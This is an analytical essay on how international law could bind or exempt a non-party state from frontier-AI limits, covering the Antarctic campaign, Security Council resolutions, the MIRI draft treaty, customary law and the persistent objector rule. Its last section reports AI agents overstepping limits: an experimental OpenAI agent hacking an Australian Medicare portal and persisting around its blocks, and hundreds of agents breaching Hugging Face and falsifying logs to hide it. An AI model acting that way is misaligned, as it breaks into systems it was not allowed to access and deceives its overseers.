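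The Assembly supported them in 1985, passing three resolutions on Antarctica by large majorities, as Beck (1986) reported in *Antarctica at the United Nations, 1985*. But such resolutions are not binding, and the treaty's parties responded by refusing to join the debates or vote. The parties were still refusing in 1993, according to *The United Nations and Antarctica 1993*. The Assembly returned to consensus in 1994. The campaign lasted until 2005, and Beck concluded in *Antarctica and the United Nations* that its main result was to reaffirm the central role of the treaty system.

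The pressure may have helped some larger states. Brazil and India became voting members in 1983, and a US diplomat told The Christian Science Monitor that China, Mexico and Nigeria might be next, as a way to co-opt opposition in the developing world (*United Nations turns the heat on Antarctica's 16-nation 'club'*, 1983). China got its vote in 1985. Malaysia had attacked the mining talks but, as an outsider, could not block the convention they produced in 1988. The convention never entered into force because Australia and France, which were voting members and could block it, turned against it.

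*The development of Malaysia's position on Antarctica* (Tepper and Haward, 2005) describes how Malaysia gradually moved from challenging the treaty's parties to working with them. Its scientists visited Antarctica as guests of Australia and New Zealand, and the parties invited it to a treaty meeting in 2002, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *Malaysia attends Treaty meeting*. The NUS Centre for International Law's *1959 Antarctic Treaty* dates its accession to 31 October 2011. The Antarctic Sun's *Growing membership* reported that it joined without voting rights. Malaysia had objected to that status in 1983. Since Malaysia never defied the treaty in Antarctica, nobody had to decide whether the treaty bound states that had not joined.

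Baker (2024), in *International law and advanced AI*, sees speed as the main advantage of starting an AI agreement with a small group of states, and a lack of legitimacy as the main weakness. He suggests that the group open its treaty to all states and commit to a global regime, and he also wants a broad range of states to have a voice in the design. The Antarctic experience suggests that this voice matters more than the right to join, since every UN member could already join the Antarctic Treaty when Malaysia began its campaign.

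### What the Security Council can impose

The UN Security Council can create a new duty for almost every state at once, which the parties to a treaty cannot do. Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, members agree to accept and carry out the Council's decisions. Under Article 103, their Charter obligations prevail over those under any other treaty, and the Vienna Convention's rules on conflicting treaties are expressly subject to that article. The Council's power still formally rests on consent, because every member accepted the Charter when it joined. But if N is a UN member, it cannot withdraw that consent for a single resolution.

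Most binding decisions of the Council concern a particular country or conflict, but two resolutions laid down general rules for all states. The Council adopted one of them, Resolution 1373, unanimously on 28 September 2001, seventeen days after the attacks on New York and Washington. It requires every state to make the financing of terrorism a crime and to freeze terrorists' assets without delay. Much of this came from a 1999 convention that only four states had ratified at the time. Almost every country was a third state to that convention and could have kept refusing its duties under Article 35, but the Council imposed some of the most important ones on all states.

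Security Council Resolution 1540, from April 2004, is a closer model for AI. It requires every state to pass and enforce laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of the hands of non-state actors, and to control related materials and exports. A similar resolution could require every government to stop companies on its territory from training models above a compute threshold. India, which was outside the NPT and had no seat on the Council that year, said before the vote that it would not accept obligations from treaties it had not signed or ratified. The resolution still bound India, though it did not make India a party to the NPT, and India passed a law on the subject in 2005.

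Critics objected that the Charter had set up the Council to deal with emergencies, not to legislate for the world. To use its strongest powers, the Council must first determine that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. But the Council makes that judgment itself, and no court has overturned either resolution, so N would be unwise to rely on this argument.

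The UN Security Council has fifteen members, and a resolution needs nine votes in favour. The five permanent members, China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, can each veto a resolution by voting against it. The other ten are elected for two-year terms. If seven of them vote against a draft or abstain, it can get at most eight votes and fails, even if all five permanent members support it.

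In December 2014 a draft Security Council resolution on ending the Israeli occupation of Palestinian territory received only eight affirmative votes. The United States voted against it, but *Draft resolution on Palestine receives only eight affirmative votes* (Sievers and Daws, 2015) explains that this was not a veto, because the draft would have failed anyway. Seven states withheld their support: the United States, the United Kingdom and five elected members (Australia, Lithuania, Nigeria, Rwanda and South Korea). The elected members therefore did not block the draft alone. To do that, seven of them would have to hold together under pressure from the permanent members. Their success might also be brief, since the Council's rules allow a sponsor to submit the same draft again after some of them have left the Council.

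For now, the United States is likely to block any binding Council rule on frontier AI. On 23 September 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that his country "totally rejects" global control of superintelligence (News, *US 'totally rejects' any attempt to control 'superintelligence'*, 2026). At the same meeting, France called for an international framework and China called for stronger regulation (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*, 2026). Two months later, António Guterres asked for common baselines for frontier systems and a multilateral framework with independent oversight (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

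The American veto protects N only while the United States opposes such rules. If the MIRI draft ever took effect, the United States would have dropped its opposition. It and China, the two governments on the draft's Executive Council, are both permanent members of the Security Council and could propose a resolution extending the draft's limits to every UN member. To block it, N would need a veto from Britain, France or Russia, or seven elected members to withhold their votes. Otherwise the resolution would bind N even though it never joined the treaty.

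### Article I of the MIRI draft

Without such a resolution, Article I has to work as an ordinary treaty provision, and most of it does. Each party promises not to develop superintelligence and to prevent anyone from developing it within its borders and jurisdiction. These promises can affect N without binding it. For example, if N's engineers rented computing power in a party's data centre, that party would have to enforce the draft's limits there.

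The promise to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures in non-party states goes further than the NPT's ban on helping other countries build nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues consider that ban too weak for AI, and point out that India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons outside the treaty. Like Article X of the Antarctic Treaty, their clause is lawful in form because the duty falls on the parties. Under it, a party could not shield N from a reasonable measure by another party. But the parties cannot make an unlawful measure lawful by agreeing on it. If one state may not send inspectors into N's data centre without permission, a hundred states may not do so either. The Antarctic clause's reference to the Charter is a reminder of this limit. Article I of the MIRI draft limits the measures themselves only by the word "reasonable".

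The rule that only parties may own or operate potentially dangerous AI chips is harder to classify. One can read it as barring parties from selling or renting such chips to N, or repairing them for N. The parties are free to promise one another this, but their promise does not cancel any earlier trade treaty with N. Under Article 30 of the Vienna Convention, the treaty that both N and the exporting state have joined governs relations between them. N could therefore complain that the exporter broke a trade commitment, and the exporter would probably invoke a security exception.

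One can also read the rule as forbidding N to own the 4,000 chips it already has. The rule would then be an obligation for a third state, with no legal effect on N until N accepts it in writing. This is true of both the published draft, which has "does not develop", and the version on the website If Anyone Builds It, which has the more formal "shall not develop". N has not consented to the presumption in Article II either, so the parties may agree among themselves to treat N's language model as an attempt at superintelligence, but in a dispute with N they would still have to prove that it is one.

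N could accept some of these duties without joining. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan declare itself bound by the agreement's principles and open to inspection, much as it already does for the NPT. N could offer a narrower written promise, for example to respect the training ceiling but not the rules on research, and ask for chips in return. N should insist on an exit clause because of Article 37.

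### The day the treaty enters into force

Suppose N has made no such promise, the Security Council has not acted, and N's engineers are eleven days into their 22-day training run when the treaty enters into force. N may let them finish. The treaty does not oblige it to report the run, declare its cluster, admit inspectors or give up any chips. Later changes to the thresholds do not bind it either. The limited duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose does not apply, because N never signed.

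N still has all the obligations it had before the treaty. It must obey the UN Charter and the Security Council's existing decisions. Resolution 1540 already requires it to have laws against private groups acquiring biological weapons, with or without the help of an AI model. If N's government, when buying the chips, made a binding promise to Washington about their use, it must keep that promise too. Customary law also applies to N. It currently sets no ceiling on training, but if one developed, N could be bound by a limit it had refused to accept by treaty.

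## Custom and the persistent objector

To escape a customary ban on large training runs, Country N would have to object while the ban was still forming. The best guide to how custom forms is the United Nations' *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018), sixteen conclusions that the International Law Commission wrote to help judges and officials decide whether a customary rule exists. The conclusions are not binding, but governments commented on them during drafting, and international courts give weight to the Commission's findings.

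### How a customary rule forms

Custom has two elements, a general practice and its acceptance as law, and each requires its own evidence. Governments roll out red carpets for visiting presidents, but the Commission points out that they do so out of courtesy, so the practice creates no legal duty. If governments declare something to be law but few of them practise it, the declaration is only an aspiration.

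The practice that creates a customary rule has to come from states or, in some areas, from international organisations such as the EU. If every frontier developer voluntarily stopped training at 10²⁴ FLOP, that would not create a customary limit. Their governments might start to create one by responding with measures such as laws, court rulings or official guidance to industry. Statements count as well as physical acts, so states without frontier developers can contribute through diplomacy. However, other states must know about the conduct, so a government that secretly holds back a training run does not contribute to the rule.

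States comply with a ban by not doing something, and it is often hard to tell why. The Commission counts inaction only if it is deliberate. If a country trains no large models because it lacks suitable chips, its inaction is not evidence of what it thinks the law requires.

The leading test comes from the *North Sea Continental Shelf* cases, which the International Court of Justice decided in 1969. Germany disagreed with Denmark and the Netherlands about how to divide the seabed. A 1958 convention used equidistance, which puts every point of the boundary equally far from the two coasts. Because Germany's coast curves inwards, this method would have given Germany a small share. Germany had signed the convention but never ratified it. Denmark and the Netherlands argued that equidistance had become custom and bound Germany anyway.

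The Court disagreed. It held that a treaty rule becomes custom only if state practice, "including that of States whose interests are specially affected", is extensive and virtually uniform. The practice must also show that states recognise a legal obligation, and the provision must be capable of serving as a general rule. A provision could meet these conditions within a short period, but the boundaries Denmark and the Netherlands cited were only a small fraction of those the world's coastal states would need to draw.

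Germany's victory helps N because it shows that a popular treaty does not automatically become law for outsiders. The parties' own compliance is weak evidence of custom. If 150 states joined the MIRI draft and none of them trained a model above 10²⁴ FLOP, they might simply be keeping a promise to one another. The Commission therefore gives particular value to what non-parties do and to how parties act towards them. If the few countries outside the treaty also stopped at 10²⁴ FLOP and said that the law required it, a customary ban would be close. N can provide evidence against such a ban by openly training its language model and saying that it has a right to do so.

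Under Conclusion 10, a state's failure to react to a practice may also be evidence that it accepts the practice as lawful, but only if the state was able to react and the circumstances called for it. The state must have known of the practice, or the practice must have been so public that it should have known, and it must have had time to respond. A reaction is usually called for when the practice harms the state's own rights or interests. For example, a government whose citizens lost access to Anthropic's models in June 2026 knew about the American directive and had a reason to complain. Its silence might suggest that it thinks a country may lawfully restrict exports of AI models, but not that it accepts a limit on training at home.

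These conditions protect small foreign ministries less than they seem to. They stop a court from using a country's silence as evidence that a rule exists, but a rule needs only broad and representative acceptance, with little or no objection. Once it exists, it binds the silent countries too, including those whose governments had no lawyer to spare for AI.

Custom can also be limited to a few states. The Court has accepted that long practice between two countries can create rights and duties between them. If Washington and Beijing followed their reported understanding on human involvement in military decisions for years and came to regard it as law, they might create such a custom, but it would impose no duties on N.

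### Who is specially affected by frontier AI

The Court did not say how to recognise a specially affected state, or how many such states must support a rule. *The Specially-Affecting States Doctrine* (2018), an article by the legal scholar Shelly Aviv Yeini, explains that the practice of these states is necessary for a rule to form but probably not sufficient. If several of them object, the rule may never form for anyone. A specially affected state therefore has some power to block a rule, but its opposition alone may not be enough.

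The United States has argued that this power belongs mainly to states that carry out the activity. In 1995, when the Court was considering the legality of nuclear weapons, the United States told the Court that customary law could not be created over the objection of the nuclear-weapon states. In 2007, it criticised a Red Cross study of the laws of war for giving states with little history of armed conflict as much weight as states with more. Sulaiman (2025), in *Specially Affected States and Custom Formation*, calls this the "most powerful states approach". Applied to frontier AI, it would favour the countries whose developers train the largest models, above all the United States and China.

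There is a reasonable argument for giving extra weight to states with leading AI companies. A government that forbids those companies to train larger models gives something up, while a state that has no means of training them gives up nothing by supporting a ban. The Commission says that practice against a state's clear interests is more likely to reflect acceptance as law. A customary ban based on the votes of a hundred countries without data centres would also have little effect on what developers do.

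Other lawyers look at who bears the consequences. Judge Mohamed Shahabuddeen, who dissented from the Court's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, wrote that whether a state is specially affected depends "not on the ownership of the weapon, but on the consequences of its use". In 2014, the Netherlands suggested extending the status to countries that lack a modern weapons technology but may face an opponent that uses it. Sulaiman also cites the African Union, which argued in a case about the Chagos Islands that former colonies were specially affected by the rules on decolonisation, and Pakistan, which used the doctrine on behalf of vulnerable states in the Court's proceedings on climate change. On this approach, a country that has never trained a model could be specially affected by frontier AI because foreign models could be used to attack its hospitals or power grid.

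Heller (2018), in *Specially-Affected States and the Formation of Custom*, develops the doctrine more systematically and accepts that a state can qualify either through its own practice or through the distinctive effect that others' practice has on it. Turkey, for example, is specially affected by refugee law because it processes so many refugees, and by the law of armed conflict because nearby wars drive those refugees across its border. Heller also treats specially affected states as equals, so that a new rule needs the support of a majority of them, and concludes that this would give countries in the Global South significant power over custom. In an abstract of an earlier draft, in Opinio Juris' *New Essay* (2017), Heller called the American approach "fatally flawed" and predicted that the United States would never accept the alternative.

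An AI example shows why. Suppose five countries build frontier models and forty others can show that those models put them at distinctive risk. If all forty-five count equally, twenty-three of the exposed countries could form a majority without any of the builders. The five builders would then have to rely on the persistent objector rule, like any other minority. If only the builders counted, three of them could prevent a customary rule from forming.

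However, the exposed countries would have to show that they are affected more than others. Shahabuddeen himself concluded that a weapon able to destroy every state affects all of them equally. If superintelligence could kill everyone, as the MIRI drafters believe, no state is specially affected, so the doctrine gives none of them extra weight. The doctrine is more useful for narrower harms, such as cyberattacks on countries with weak defences or the loss of access to models that a country's public services depend on.

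The Commission's text is closer to Heller's view than to Washington's. The Commission describes specially affected states as those "particularly involved in the relevant activity" or "most likely to be concerned with the alleged rule", and adds that the term does not refer to power. In foreign investment law, for example, it looks to countries that receive investment as well as those that export capital. By analogy, states that use frontier AI should count as well as those that build it. According to Sulaiman, China argued similarly in its comments to the Commission that any state with a "concrete influence" on a rule should qualify, whatever its size or strength. China now has frontier developers, so it would qualify under either approach.

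Even so, a court would be very unlikely to find a customary ban on training while the United States and China both rejected it, because they account for so much of the practice. Broadening the category makes it harder for builders to create custom on their own, but exposed countries would still have little chance of imposing a ban on them. N has a fair claim to belong to the category, because it has the means to exceed a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP and a ban would end its language project. It would still need allies, since one objector can seldom prevent a rule from forming.

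### The persistent objector rule

A state that cannot prevent a customary rule from forming may still be able to avoid being bound by it. A *persistent objector* is a state that clearly opposed a rule while it was forming and has opposed it ever since. The British lawyer Ian Brownlie coined the term in 1966, but the idea is much older. Aviv Yeini (2022), in *The Persistent Objector Doctrine*, quotes the Dutch jurist Cornelius van Bynkershoek, who wrote in 1721 that even a consensus of all nations except one does not bind that one.

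Conclusion 15 of the Commission's text sets out the modern conditions:

- The state must object while the rule is still forming.
- It must express the objection clearly, so that nobody can doubt that it rejects the rule or does not intend to be bound.
- It must make the objection known to other states. A speech to its own parliament is not enough unless the government also communicates it abroad.
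- It must maintain the objection, both before and after the rule comes into being. It need not respond to every event, but it must repeat itself when silence would suggest that it had given up.

A state that meets all four conditions is exempt until it drops its objection, after which the rule applies to it. The rule continues to bind other states throughout. A state claiming the exemption must prove that it qualifies. Paragraph 3 of Conclusion 15 leaves aside the question of peremptory norms, the small group of rules from which no state may depart.

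A *late objector* is a state that objects only after the rule has formed, and it gets no exemption. It can be hard to tell whether an objection is late, because nobody announces the date on which a custom forms. Michael Akehurst, a British international lawyer, suggested accepting objections made soon after a rule forms. The Commission does not go that far and advises states to object as early as possible. A late objection may still have some political value, since customs change when enough states stop following them, but until then a late objector that doesn't follow the rule is breaking the law.

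A *new state* is bound by the customs that exist when it becomes independent, although it had no earlier chance to object. Existing states with no stake in AI yet could face a similar problem. A country that owns no chips while a customary limit on training forms might say nothing because the matter seems remote. If it builds its first large cluster ten years later and objects then, it is legally a late objector. The persistent objector rule therefore favours governments that can foresee what they will want to do.

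Lawyers usually cite two judgments for the persistent objector rule, both more than seventy years old. The *Asylum* case of 1950 concerned Víctor Raúl Haya de la Torre, a Peruvian opposition leader wanted for military rebellion, who had taken refuge in Colombia's embassy in Lima. Colombia argued that a Latin American custom allowed it to decide alone that the offence was political, which would have obliged Peru to let him leave the country. The Court found no such custom. It added that even if one existed, Colombia could not have invoked it against Peru, which had repudiated it by not ratifying the 1933 and 1939 treaties that contained it.

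In the *Fisheries* case of 1951, Britain complained that Norway was arresting British trawlers in waters that Norway had enclosed with long straight lines along its coast. Britain relied on a supposed rule that a line across the mouth of a bay could be no longer than ten nautical miles. The Court held that this was not a general rule, because some states had adopted other limits. It added that the rule would not apply to Norway in any event, because Norway had always opposed attempts to apply it to the Norwegian coast.

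In each case, the Court considered the objection only after deciding that there was no customary rule. Critics therefore regard both passages as *obiter dicta*, remarks that were not needed for the result. The legal scholar Patrick Dumberry adds that the Asylum case concerned a regional custom and so does not bear on general ones. These criticisms are fair, but the persistent objector rule no longer depends on the two judgments. The Commission found that governments and most writers accept the rule, and a court today could cite that acceptance.

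The Asylum judgment could also mislead a country like N. The Court treated Peru's failure to ratify as a repudiation of the rule. Under Conclusion 15, failure to ratify would probably be too ambiguous to count as an objection, because states stay out of treaties for many reasons, including cost and delay in parliament. N's absence from the MIRI draft would not in itself be an objection to a customary ban.

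### How well the rule works

James Green, a British law professor who wrote a book on the persistent objector rule, defends it by pointing to its practical benefits. Aviv Yeini's account of the book lists eight. Objectors get a sense of security, time to adjust, a bargaining tool and a way to save face. Other states get early warning of a dispute and closer scrutiny of the proposed rule, and the two sides share the burden of disagreement. Finally, a powerful state that strongly opposes a rule can lawfully reject it, so it is less likely to simply violate it.

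Aviv Yeini finds that last benefit among the most convincing, along with the persistent objector rule's role in bargaining. States that support a new rule can move ahead without waiting for the slowest, and an objector that expects an exemption has less reason to fight the new rule. For an AI ban, this could be useful if the objector wanted to train one modest language model, but much less useful if it hosted a leading developer, since the exemption would cover the training the ban was meant to prevent.

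Dumberry's deeper objection is to the concept itself, because a rule from which states may dissent is, in Dumberry's view, not custom at all. Aviv Yeini replies that this ignores the difference between a group of specially affected states, which can prevent a rule from forming, and an ordinary objector, which only exempts itself. Yeini's reply seems right, since a general practice has never had to be unanimous and a rule can therefore exist despite one dissenter. Whether the rule should bind the dissenter is a separate question. Lawyers' answers depend on whether they think international law rests on the consent of each state or on the needs of the community of states.

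The Indian scholar B. S. Chimni criticises the rule on other grounds, arguing that Western capitalist powers developed it after the start of the Cold War to protect their interests. The history is more mixed, since the judgments of 1950 and 1951 favoured Peru and Norway, and Norway's opponent was Britain, then one of the world's main naval powers. But Chimni has a point about who can use the rule now. A government has to notice an emerging custom early, send diplomats to object in several places and keep objecting for decades, which is all easier for a large foreign ministry.

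Aviv Yeini's own criticism concerns consistency. Most scholars hold that a single act accepting the rule ends the exemption, but few have asked which acts contradict an objection. Turkey, for instance, long objected to a customary ban on anti-personnel landmines. It then agreed with Bulgaria that neither would use such mines in their border area, which Green regarded as inconsistent. Aviv Yeini disagrees, because a state can deny that the law forbids mines without wanting to use them everywhere. If every act of restraint counts against objectors, they have a reason to take more extreme positions than they hold. Aviv Yeini would end a state's exemption only for conduct that logically contradicts its objection and that the state acknowledges as its own position.

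This matters for AI safety as well as fairness. Under the stricter view, N might worry that it would lose the right to go higher later if it voluntarily stopped at 10²³ FLOP, and so train a larger model than it needs. Conclusion 15 eases this worry somewhat because a clear verbal objection is enough, so N need not exceed the limit to show that it objects.

Few states have clearly succeeded in using the rule. The Commission writes that states and courts invoke and recognise it "not infrequently". Joseph Weiler, a former editor of the *European Journal of International Law*, called it almost irrelevant in practice. In 1985 the American lawyer Ted Stein reported that, apart from the Asylum and Fisheries cases, he had found no state that had claimed or received an exemption under the rule. States have since invoked it more, but often without success.

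The United States relied on the persistent objector rule before the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights in the *Domingues* case, to defend executing people for crimes they committed before they turned eighteen. It cited objections it had made in many international bodies. In 2002 the Commission replied that US federal law already set the minimum age at eighteen and that the United States had ratified the Fourth Geneva Convention without a reservation on the point. It also held that the ban was peremptory, so it would have bound even a consistent objector. Britain made a similar argument in an arbitration over the Chagos Islands, claiming that it had rejected a legal right to self-determination throughout the 1950s and 1960s. Mauritius cited a 1961 UN resolution affirming that right, which Britain had voted for. The tribunal did not decide the point.

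An objector may also give up without losing a court case. For decades, the United States insisted that a country's territorial sea could extend no more than three nautical miles from its coast, while more and more states claimed twelve. In 1988, it claimed twelve itself. A state can be legally free to ignore a rule but gain little by doing so once the other states follow it.

Powerful states nevertheless do object. In July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans possession as well as use. No nuclear-armed state took part. On 24 October 2018, more than two years before the treaty entered into force, the five nuclear-weapon states under the NPT issued a joint statement. They said that they would not sign or ratify the treaty, that it would not bind them, and that they did not accept that it contributed to the development of customary law.

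The five states' statement helps to prevent a custom from forming, since they own most of the world's nuclear weapons and can say that no representative practice exists without them. If a custom forms anyway, they have an early, clear and public objection on record. N could copy the statement almost word for word, but would gain only the recorded objection. N could also use the statement as a precedent. If Washington and Beijing one day claimed that an AI treaty had become binding on everyone, N could point out that both had denied that a widely supported treaty on nuclear weapons could become binding on them.

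### Whether any frontier AI custom exists yet

No customary rule specific to frontier AI exists as of late 2026. General customary rules do apply to AI, including a state's duty not to let its territory be used to harm other states. But none of them limits how large a model a country may train or requires it to report a training run.

State practice contradicts a customary limit on training compute. The United States and China allow their developers to train models far above 10²⁴ FLOP. Governments that have adopted thresholds have set them at different levels and attached different consequences to them. The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and places extra duties on its developer. A US executive order of 2023 required reports on models above 10²⁶ FLOP, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Neither measure banned training,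 and neither the EU nor the United States said that international law required it to act. The ten-mile rule failed in the Fisheries case because states had adopted different limits, and a customary compute threshold would fail today for the same reason.

The September Call and the Paris Call do not supply the missing evidence for a customary rule, because both are non-binding and company signatures on the Paris Call are not state practice. The American rejection of global control at the Security Council in September also counts against a rule, because a court would cite it to show that one of the most involved states does not accept any such rule as law.

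A customary rule could form later, but it probably wouldn't include a numerical limit. Custom requires virtually uniform conduct over some period, and states cannot uniformly follow a limit that keeps changing, as the one in the MIRI draft would, unless an institution tells them the current limit. A broader principle is more plausible, such as that no state may knowingly allow the creation of superintelligence, or that governments must supervise very large training runs. States could follow such a principle for years while the thresholds in their own laws changed.

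### Country N's objection

N would therefore have to decide which rule it was objecting to. It does not want to create superintelligence, and a principle against doing so might even protect N from other countries' projects. It objects to a fixed ceiling that applies to a language model of a size others trained long ago. If N rejected both the principle and the ceiling, it would look reckless and could lose the allies it needs to stop the ceiling from becoming custom.

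N's note might state that N supports international action against superintelligence but does not accept that customary law limits the computation used for training in its territory. It should add that N will not be bound by such a limit if other states come to recognise it as law. The first statement is evidence that no such rule exists, and the second preserves N's exemption if one emerges.

N should send the note to the UN Secretary-General and ask for it to be circulated to all member states, so that nobody can later claim not to have known about it. It should do this when governments begin to negotiate a ceiling or to describe one as a legal duty. A treaty's entry into force would not in itself create a custom, but N would be unwise to wait for it, because other governments may by then have made years of statements while N stayed silent.

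David Colson, a former US State Department lawyer whose work Aviv Yeini discusses, suggested that the more isolated a state is, the more actively it should object. An occasional reminder may be enough if thirty countries share N's position, but if N is alone, it should respond whenever others would expect it to, as in the following examples.

| Occasion | What N should do | What could cost N its exemption |
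|---|---|---|
| Governments start negotiating a training ceiling | Send its note to all UN members | Objecting only at home |
| The General Assembly votes on a resolution that calls the ceiling a legal duty | Vote against it and explain why | Voting in favour |
| N promises to respect the ceiling in return for chips | Write that it accepts the limit only as part of this bargain | Saying that the law already requires the limit |
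| Another state protests about N's cluster | Reply in writing and repeat the objection | Leaving the protest unanswered |
| N's highest court hears a case about the cluster | Put the objection in the government's pleadings | A judgment that applies the ceiling as custom |

The bargain over chips needs the most careful wording. N could reasonably accept a limit by agreement while denying that custom imposes it, but given the dispute over Turkey's landmine agreement, it should state that denial explicitly. The risk in a UN vote is easier to overlook. A diplomat who supports a long resolution on AI safety because of its paragraphs on access may also be supporting a sentence about a duty to limit training. N can vote for the resolution and record its disagreement with that sentence.

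If N does all of this, it has a good legal case but is not certain to win. No court is likely to hear the matter unless both sides accept its jurisdiction, so N and its critics might argue for years over whether the objection was early and consistent enough. The exemption allows N to train above the ceiling without breaching the customary rule, but it does not oblige anyone to sell N chips.

### If the ban becomes peremptory

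Most lawyers agree that a state cannot exempt itself from a peremptory norm, or *jus cogens*, by persistently objecting to it. Article 53 of the Vienna Convention defines such a norm as one that the international community of states as a whole accepts and recognises as allowing no derogation. Only a later norm of the same kind can change it. The usual examples are the bans on aggression, genocide, slavery, torture and apartheid. The International Law Commission left the question of persistent objection to these norms open in 2018, then adopted the majority view in its separate 2022 conclusions on peremptory norms.

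The phrase "as a whole" means a very large and representative majority, so N could not prevent a ban from becoming peremptory by refusing to recognise it. Apartheid is the clearest precedent. South Africa claimed to be a persistent objector, but other states did not recognise an exemption. Heller recounts that, in the nuclear weapons proceedings, Samoa argued that the world had not waited for South Africa to agree to the ban on apartheid, even though it was surely the state "most specially affected". The outcome is less clear if the main powers in a field object. Gennady Danilenko, a scholar of international lawmaking, found it hard to imagine peremptory rules on outer space that a major space power opposed, and the same would probably be true of AI rules that the United States or China opposed.

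If both of them supported a ban and almost every other state agreed, N's earlier notes and votes would no longer protect it. N would have to stop any training run that the norm covered. The run it had already completed would remain lawful, because a new norm does not apply retroactively. But N might have to stop using the finished model if the norm also forbade possession. Any agreement for a supplier to help N exceed the limit would become void.

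Much would depend on what the norm covered. States might well come to accept that no country may ever deliberately create an AI meant to destroy humanity. They are much less likely to treat a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP as equally absolute, since it is hard to say that a limit allows no exceptions when a technical body can raise or lower it. If only the broader norm were absolute, N's opponents would have to prove that its language model violated that norm, and the model's size alone would not be enough.

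## Objecting that the rules are too weak

Country N wanted other states to leave its language model alone, but many governments worry more about what companies in other countries will train under lax rules. Baker points out that harm from a misused or malfunctioning AI system is unlikely to stay inside the few countries that build the most advanced systems.

The persistent objector rule can't help governments that think the rules are too weak. Suppose the United States and China settle on a training ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP, other states follow it for years, and it becomes customary international law. A smaller state, N, thinks the ceiling should be a hundred times lower, and it objects early, clearly and often enough to earn an exemption. The ceiling then does not apply to N, but N's cluster would need about 20 years to reach it anyway. American and Chinese companies can still train up to the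 ceiling, because N's objection exempts N without imposing a duty on anyone else.

A state that thinks the rules are too weak needs to base its objection on a duty that already binds the developers' home states. A weak treaty between the United States and China would not cancel such a duty towards states outside the treaty. The best candidate is the duty under customary international law not to cause significant harm to other states, often called the *no-harm rule*.

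### From Trail Smelter to Pulp Mills

Lawyers usually trace the rule to the *Trail Smelter* arbitration between the United States and Canada. Fumes from a smelter in British Columbia had drifted across the border and damaged crops and timber in Washington State. In 1941 the tribunal held that no state may "use or permit the use of its territory" to cause such injury in another, if the case is serious and there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury. The tribunal held Canada responsible for the smelter's conduct, although a private company owned it.

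In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice said that states have a broader duty not to knowingly let anyone use their territory to violate other states' rights. It applied this duty to Albania after two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters and more than forty sailors died. The Court never established who laid the mines, but it found that Albania must have known about them and should have warned the ships.

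*Pulp Mills*, decided in 2010, concerned a mill that Uruguay had authorised on a river it shares with Argentina. The Court held that a state must use "all the means at its disposal" to prevent activities on its territory from significantly damaging another state's environment. It found, by 13 votes to 1, that Uruguay had broken its duties to inform and negotiate with Argentina before authorising the mill. It also found, by 11 to 3, that Uruguay had not broken its duties to prevent pollution, since Argentina had not proved that the mill was polluting the river. The Court declared the breach but awarded Argentina no compensation, and the mill stayed open.

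The standard in these cases is *due diligence*. A state must take the measures reasonably expected of it to prevent harm, but it does not have to succeed. The Court gave its fullest account of the standard in its climate opinion of July 2025. A state must regulate private operators, monitor them and enforce the rules. It must assess serious risks in advance and, where necessary, notify and consult the states in danger. It may not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to ignore plausible signs of danger. The standard is stricter when the possible harm is more likely or more serious, and rich and capable states must do more than poor ones.

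The Court wrote all this about the environment. Corfu Channel shows that a related duty exists outside environmental law, but governments disagree about how far it extends to computer networks. In 2015, a group of UN experts listed this duty among voluntary norms for cyberspace. France and the Netherlands regard due diligence in cyberspace as a legal obligation, while Britain and Israel have doubted that state practice supports one. A government accused of failing to supervise an AI developer would probably cite that disagreement first in its defence.

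### The breach of Australia's Medicare portal

One test is an incident from June 2026, when OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. One of the model's tasks was to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, according to the company statement quoted in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026).

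Early on 19 June, the agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It had found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. The company told the agency responsible on 10 September by emailing a mailbox for tips from the public, and staff did not notice the email until the following afternoon. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach on 23 September.

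OpenAI is not part of the US government, so Australia could not treat the hack as an act of the United States. It would have to argue that the US government had failed to supervise the company. The Court took the same approach to private polluters in the climate opinion, holding that a state is responsible for its own failure to regulate them.

Harm would be the weakest part of a claim over the June breach. The portal held only aggregate data, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened anyone's medical records. In its first email, the company also reported no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials, but it later said the agent had retrieved some. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Albanese conveyed Australia's "extreme concern" to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Albanese later called the hack minor, and a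 court would probably agree that the damage was not significant. However, the duty to prevent harm also covers a risk of significant harm, which the Court assesses by combining the harm's probability with its severity. The agent kept looking for a way around the portal's blocks until it found one, and another agent might do that to a hospital's systems. Australia could therefore make a stronger case if it relied on that risk instead of the damage from the breach.

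The Medicare breach may have been the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, so in June the United States could still say that it couldn't have foreseen the breach because nothing like it had happened before. In July, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide it, according to a Reuters report cited by VOA. Anthropic, Google and Meta have also disclosed incidents, so the United States can no longer say that it has had no warning. If an American company's agent broke into another government's systems now, the United States would find it much harder to defend having done nothing.

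The United States has power over its developers, as its June directive on Anthropic's models showed. Due diligence also requires a working system of rules and monitoring. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that the new incident channel between the United States and China could work only after both countries had domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. Australia could cite the lack of such rules in the United States as a failure of due diligence.

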